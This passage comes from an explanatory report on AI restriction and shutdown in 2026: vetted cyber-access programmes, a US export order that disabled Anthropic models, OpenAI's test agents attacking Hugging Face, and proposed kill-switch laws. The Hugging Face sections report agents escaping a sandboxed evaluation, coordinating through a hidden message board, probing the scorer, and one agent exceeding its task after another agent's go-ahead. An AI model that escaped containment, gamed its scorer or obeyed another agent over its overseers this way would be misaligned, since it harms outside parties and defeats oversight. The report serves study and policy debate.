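| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check; no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of expertise, background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |
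| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Individuals need an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Separate approval with stronger checks |

A penetration testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has recently been credited with discovering a publicly catalogued flaw or is accredited by an industry body such as CREST. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, although high demand has slowed reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

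OpenAI applies its standard cyber safeguards on Astra to everyone outside Daybreak Red, including Daybreak Blue customers. Red customers get fewer refusals, but only on requests for which they have switched Daybreak on. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, requires a further approval. OpenAI says buying its services doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, and it forbids customers to pass their access on to others.

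### The links in the chain

State boards decide who may prescribe medicines, and they earn nothing from drug sales. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves who may buy the restricted version of their own product. They have reasons to be strict, since an attack by an approved customer would damage their reputation and invite regulation. But they also compete for these customers, and lenient vetting brings in more of them. Florida's opioid clinics showed that gatekeepers may approve people too freely when they profit from access and nobody outside is checking. The US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access and in a similar Anthropic programme for biologists, which gives the most sensitive uses some outside scrutiny.

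Approving a testing firm is more like giving a hospital a stock of morphine than writing a prescription. A prescription covers one patient, and the doctor who signs it can lose their licence over it, while Red Team Access covers up to 75 people and any number of tests. Anthropic asks companies that test their own systems to confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This is the closest either scheme comes to a prescription, but the approver usually works for the customer. Many testers hold certificates that show skill, but these are not state licences to practise.

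Use is easier to control after access is granted for AI than for medicine. A pharmacist can't see what happens to the tablets once the patient leaves, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and cut a customer off at any time. Some requests from approved customers are still refused.

Records are part of this advantage. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to investigate misuse. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but the arrangement would work badly if the customer were misusing the model. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt Daybreak customers from data retention.

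Neither company describes a shared register of rejected or expelled customers, comparable to the states' opioid databases. Without one, a customer expelled by one AI company could simply apply to another.

Access can also spread to people who were never approved, as when patients share painkillers with relatives. An attacker with a stolen password could do everything its owner is allowed to do, so OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key and Anthropic makes its customers replace access keys at least every seven days. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

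There is little evidence on whether vetting has reduced misuse. The companies' descriptions of their programmes don't include how many attackers they turned away or how often approved customers broke the rules. The 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing suggest that defenders benefited, but attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody repairs it, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Neither company's records would include an attacker who gave up on a closed model and downloaded an open-weight one.

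### How long a restriction can last

A prescription rule can stay effective for decades, but a restriction on an AI model works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Anyone can then run a copy without going through a supplier or being vetted, and can remove its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A restriction on a closed model can therefore keep an ability away from attackers for, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

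Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. For hacking, its *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI estimated the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, down from an earlier 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

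The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understated the gap by almost half. The post acknowledges that its data were imperfect. AISI also counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so rivals might need longer than usual to match it.

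If open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Anthropic took about eight weeks of that time to admit the second group of organisations. Individual researchers could not apply for a Mythos model through the verification programme until October, six months after the first release. By then Anthropic had stronger models to offer them, and its scanning product had been available to business customers since August. But small defenders outside Project Glasswing had lost most of the head start. Stricter vetting keeps out more attackers but also leaves defenders less time before open-weight models catch up.

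Companies can try to lengthen the lag before rivals catch up. One way to build a cheaper rival is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says distillers use thousands of fake accounts, and it has made it harder for new accounts to extract its models' reasoning. Checking customers' identities could also help, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory that reached the same ability through its own research.

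Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic in the same article replied that criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

In an Epoch AI experiment published in October 2026, GLM-5.3, which people could already use without anyone's permission, turned Firefox security repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code for a repair before users receive the update, which leaves time for such attacks. No vetting scheme could have prevented them, but the developers could reduce the danger by shortening that delay.

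## Real shutdowns and pauses of AI systems in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US Department of Commerce, and late that day it disabled both models for everyone. A vetting scheme, by contrast, can remove a single customer.

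### An export order that stopped a model worldwide

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

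Anthropic shut everyone out of Fable 5, although Americans in the United States could legally have kept using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those people could still use Anthropic's other models.

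Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everybody but not for foreigners alone, which electrical engineers would call poor selectivity. Nationality was also a poor measure of the danger, since the order as written would have let a criminal in Ohio keep the model while cutting off a hospital in France.

The evidence against Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick's letter didn't describe the concern, and officials at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

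If Anthropic is right, the shutdown was close to a nuisance trip, because attackers could get whatever it blocked from other sources. But Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, since it wanted its product back, and the government gives a different account. Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, told S&P Global that the order was based on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and not on a phone call.

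When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since officials might consider a model too dangerous even with strong safeguards. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the government's assessment.

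### Eighteen days to restart

Anthropic withdrew the models in a few hours, but restoring access took much longer. Its engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for everyone else and for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

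The people who lost access to Mythos 5 for those two weeks were using it to defend important software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

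### Was it the wrong tool?

Lieu sees the June order as proof that the government needs a kill switch law. In his view, officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined risk thresholds and gave them no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

He is right about the thresholds. The claim that officials had no intermediate options is less accurate, because the order was partial and Lutnick later relaxed it in stages. But those stages only determined who could use the model. Officials had no obvious way under export law to restrict what the model could do, for example by turning off only its hacking abilities.

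The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Kessler's bureau tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because it covered people who only use a model.

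When someone abroad uses Fable 5, they send it a question and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't cover this kind of remote access, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats as unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Anthropic complied the same day, so the shutdown worked without anyone having to settle that question. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter to Lutnick from the office of Rep. Liccardo, raised questions about what the new use of these powers meant for other AI developers.

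Kessler defended the procedure. A letter like Lutnick's doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. That makes it quick, as an emergency stop should be. But Lutnick's department then also decided when Anthropic could restart, and there was no published standard for what the company had to fix.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but that a standard that allowed a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new models. Axios reports that the government also reviewed an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

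### The attack on Hugging Face

In June everyone knew which models to turn off, but when OpenAI's agents attacked another company for three days in July, OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. This timeline draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

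| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline after the agents overload it |
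| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and blocks the evaluation |

Axios reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By 27 June, staff had traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. But on 5 July, the leaders handling the server failure didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Like the managers on the platforms connected to Piper Alpha, people at OpenAI could see that something was wrong but not how bad it was.

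The stop on 5 July could have prevented the attack. OpenAI cancelled the agents' stolen credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the server, which also erased their messages. It then restarted the evaluations, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. Like someone resetting a breaker without finding the fault, OpenAI had closed one route without addressing why the agents kept looking for a way out.

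The test itself was part of that reason. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could report a task as impossible and stop would have had less reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI now says it is training its models to report impossible tasks and stop.

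### Who stopped the attack

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them.

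No one at OpenAI intervened during the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Whatever the cause, the drop shows why a fixed time limit is useful, since it stops agents even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out suspicious events. It removed the attackers' programs, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards had treated the victim as an attacker during an emergency, which is an especially harmful kind of nuisance trip.

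On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because its investigation of the new alert had found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

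### Stopping the agents and clearing up after them

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and on 20 July blocked it from running at all. Shutting down the experimental model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with its model family had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down. The company is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations by type across all its computers, which suggests that it had no quick way to do so in July.

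Stopping the agents also left some of the danger in place, much as a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The agents had installed small programs that kept fetching new instructions on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could stop the agents that wrote the instructions, but Hugging Face had to remove the programs. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access.

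The agents also had their own stop signals, posting words such as HOLD and STOP on the message board to coordinate. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because it recognised that this went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued. Restarting a machine normally requires authority, but this agent accepted a restart order from an agent it did not know. Other agents refused to take part.

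Most of the evidence on how OpenAI responded comes from OpenAI. METR's work covered events up to 13 July, so it didn't examine the delay before the alert of 19 July or the staged shutdown afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the limits on METR's work. However, OpenAI described its own failures in some detail, and Hugging Face's earlier disclosure supports OpenAI's account of the attack.

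### OpenAI's pause in August

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, though nobody had ordered it to. OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and move staff to safety and security. The pause delayed research at "significant cost", but it was a much easier kind of stop to order than the one in June because it took no existing product away from customers.

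By 26 August some research was slowly resuming, while other projects still needed better security. The largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI was doing smaller runs first to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Restarting a system in small stages is sensible when nobody is sure what went wrong, because a small-scale failure is easier to contain.

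OpenAI allows work that involves tools to resume only under its new monitoring and its 30-minute rule. The company is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alarm, and it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff evidently lacked guidance on this in June and July.

The restart decisions stayed inside OpenAI. A group of its safety managers advises the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's leaders bear the cost of every extra week offline, so they have a reason to restart early. The June order had the opposite weakness, because Commerce officials could keep a model offline without bearing the cost.

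### Noticing, understanding and reach

In the Hugging Face case, recognising the danger took far longer than stopping the evaluation. Agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI blocked the evaluation a day after that alert. The delay arose mainly because people didn't understand the signs they had. A team saw some of the behaviour in May, and the alert of 27 June came only a day after the agents had taken control of the shared server. More alarms alone might therefore not have helped.

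The June shutdown was ordered within three days of the models' release and took hours to carry out. Most of the 18 days were spent agreeing on when it was safe to restart. A kill switch speeds up carrying out the order, but not deciding to shut down or agreeing on when to restart.

In both cases the developer, or a cloud company working with it, controlled the computers the models ran on. The July agents sent commands far outside OpenAI's network, but OpenAI could still end them by stopping the model on those computers. The agents also seem to have been trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, and the events of June and July don't answer that question.

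No one in these cases had to stop a model whose weights were already public. Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" in an interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whether the model behind it was hosted by a company or open-weight. If it had been open-weight, no developer could have turned it off, and Hugging Face could only have defended its own servers and tried to find whoever was running the agents.

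## Proposals to require AI kill switches, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it took another nine days to find and shut down the last version of its experimental model. No US law required the company to be able to shut the model down, let alone to do it faster. Lawmakers in Washington and California spent much of the second half of 2026 trying to pass such a law.

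### Earlier stop requirements

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The promise was about what to build, like the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Some newspapers called the Seoul promise a kill switch, although it included no means of halting a model already in use.

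In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers of the most expensive models, before they started training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown had to cover training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Critics still feared that the bill would stifle innovation and harm open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public".

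Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, which must bring it to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase would fit a machinery standard. However, the duty concerns particular uses and doesn't give officials a way to halt a general-purpose model. It also hasn't taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

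### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. Despite the article's title, the agents had been inside Hugging Face since 11 July, though the drafters had no way of knowing it.

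The draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the main powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the department's cybersecurity agency. A company has to comply if all of these are true:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface.
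- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting the income of affiliated companies.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the draft means one particular model, Fable 5 would have been exempt until January 2027, by which time Anthropic had replaced it with a stronger version. This problem doesn't arise if the phrase covers the whole Claude family. The compute test could stop covering some models as cloud prices fall. If prices halved, the computing for a model that takes $150 million at today's prices would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer apply to it. The draft partly addresses both problems by requiring the department to update its definitions every year.

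The department would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The draft doesn't explain how the fourth differs from the first, or whether it extends to training. The draft also directs the department to consider requiring gentler measures that match the severity of a risk. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This would fill a gap in export law, under which officials in June could restrict only who used Fable 5.

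An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which can be any of these events outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
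- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The draft's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The thresholds are very uneven, since accidental harm counts only once it reaches $100 million, while even trivial concealment counts. An agent that deletes a log file to tidy up a folder might qualify. The Secretary can order only what is proportionate to the incident, so such a case should lead to a mild order or none, but much would depend on the Secretary's judgment.

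Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can and confirm that it has complied. Officials would check compliance through an audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is automatically denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

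Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The higher fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers could afford to pay it for some time, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

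### The two incidents the sponsors cite

The Office of Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but the draft bill doesn't clearly cover either.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains why the bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack. The attack began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and it involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could reply that the draft defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the draft never defines "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation still counted as such. Some exclusion is reasonable, because companies should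 be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting each case. The exclusion could end when an agent accesses a computer that belongs to someone else.

The problem in June was different. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 for exploit code and got it, but this was not an incident of the kind the bill lists. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions credible risk only where it describes the graduated tools that companies might have to build.

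The bill would let officials act early against a model that misbehaves, because concealment and tampering are warning signs. But if people misuse a model that follows instructions, officials might have to wait until the damage is done, and even then they would have to show that the developer or operator hadn't intended the model's conduct.

### Bills that leave the switch with companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a lighter rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, but the seller would decide when to use it. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican from New Jersey, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). A bipartisan group had introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September. That bill would have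 the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents.

Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad duties, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

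Paul's question is a fair one about an open-ended mandate, but Lieu's thresholds resolve most of it, since few medical software firms earn $500 million from a single AI system. The draft also covers companies that build a frontier model into a larger product, so a big supplier of hospital software could still fall under the law. For such a company, the graduated measures matter more than the switch, because a hospital may manage without one feature but not without its records.

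Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it might abuse. But a law that only required OpenAI to have a switch would have changed nothing on 27 June, when its staff chose not to stop the evaluation.

### California's plan

In September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules, including how to require a kill switch. He was responding to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from their tests. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm over AI. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI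 alignment.

The report makes the developer first responsible for containing a dangerous model. State officials would step in only if the developer refused to act or could not. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of people losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect at once and stay in force during a court review, unless the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate the incident and update its guidance.

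Companies would also have to prepare for a shutdown. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in Arabic, describes containment plans that developers would draw up with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test the plans and check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

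This would cover more of a company's work than Lieu's bill does, because an order could apply to training and wouldn't have to wait for an incident. An order might have covered the July evaluation if state officials had known about it. The report also proposes shortening the deadline for telling the state about serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. Lieu's bill allows 15 days. Even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

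The testers' independence matters too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the panel suggested having state officials assign auditors to companies and letting the state revoke an auditor's licence. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 show why this is sensible, since the boat owners paid them.

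Random Lengths News lists another proposed power, to cap the use of AI to design its successors, which would be more like a speed limit than a kill switch. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use for automated AI research, so that officials could see when a company was approaching the cap.

### Prospects in December 2026

None of these American proposals had become law by early December. Lieu's bill, now H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wanted a vote before the session ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to introduce it again.

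The bill's chances looked better in the next Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and the party won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Donald Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

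Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The Associated Press reports that he prefers "self-policing", and that in September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mostly on internal and outside auditors. Still, he would not necessarily veto a narrow shutdown bill. Kennedy, Kean and Moran are all Republicans, and Trump might prefer a rule that leaves the switch with companies to one that gives it to the government.

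California's recommendations aren't binding. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". In Congress, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, two parts of California's plan. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

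The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", which points to a real difficulty for any country with few large developers of its own. A British order could stop a company from serving British customers or close a data centre in Britain, but the same model would keep running in Virginia. This objection is weaker against a switch meant for accidents inside the country, such as when an agent running on British servers damages a British hospital.

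### Where a switch could sit

A lathe has one obvious place for a stop button, within the operator's reach, but an AI system has several possible places. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that run from the hardware up to the software through which a model acts (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out an order and may not be the developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions.

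The table arranges examples from the guide by level and adds the companies that would usually control each one. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to a data centre | Data-centre operator |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Internet or cloud provider |
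| Access to the model | Suspend one account | Close the service to everyone | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model |
| Agent software | Block one harness | Block every harness of that type | Developer or business customer |

If a criminal uses a commercial model to attack a bank, the developer can close the account without harming anyone else. But if an agent escapes from a company's test and runs on rented servers in three countries without the company's knowledge, the developer has no account to close. Somebody has to find the servers and then persuade three cloud providers, who may never have heard of the agent, to disconnect them at about the same time.

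Feldgoise and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who issues an order needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. The audits and inspections in Lieu's bill are a good way to do the last of these. But the bill allows orders only to the company that operates and sells the system. In the second example, that company has lost control of the agent, and whoever rents out the three servers may have no duties under the bill. California's containment plans come closer to solving this problem because developers would agree on them with cloud providers beforehand, though only with the providers they normally use.

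### Chips that need permission to run

A switch in the chip itself would work even if nobody knew who was running a model. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed putting a protected module in each advanced AI chip to check for approved software and a valid licence. If the issuer didn't renew the licence, it would expire and the chip would stop working. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, for example by making smuggled chips useless, but the same module could also be used to shut chips down remotely.

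In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a faster version to Hall. A chip would stop unless it received a message every minute. This design is fail-safe in the same way as Westinghouse's automatic air brake.

How often a chip must renew its permission to run determines how quickly officials can stop it. If each licence lasts 30 days and chips renew on different dates, refusing renewal takes an average of 15 days to stop them. That is fast enough for a smuggled chip but far too slow for an attack in progress. If chips need a message every minute, they stop almost at once when officials withhold it, but also when the transmitter fails. A transmitter that worked 99.99% of the time would still be down for about 53 minutes a year (0.0001 × 525,600), and every chip that relied on it would stop at the same time. A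 second, independent transmitter would make accidental stops rarer, but officials would have to turn off both in an emergency.

Licensed chips are the only design here that could stop an open-weight model running on a third party's servers. But unless the chip could identify which model it was running, a stop would also halt other work on the same hardware, such as weather forecasting and medical research. Chips sold before the rule would lack the module, and owners with enough money and skill might disable it because they have physical access to the chip. CNAS acknowledged that manufacturers would have to make the modules much harder to tamper with.

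### One word for many switches

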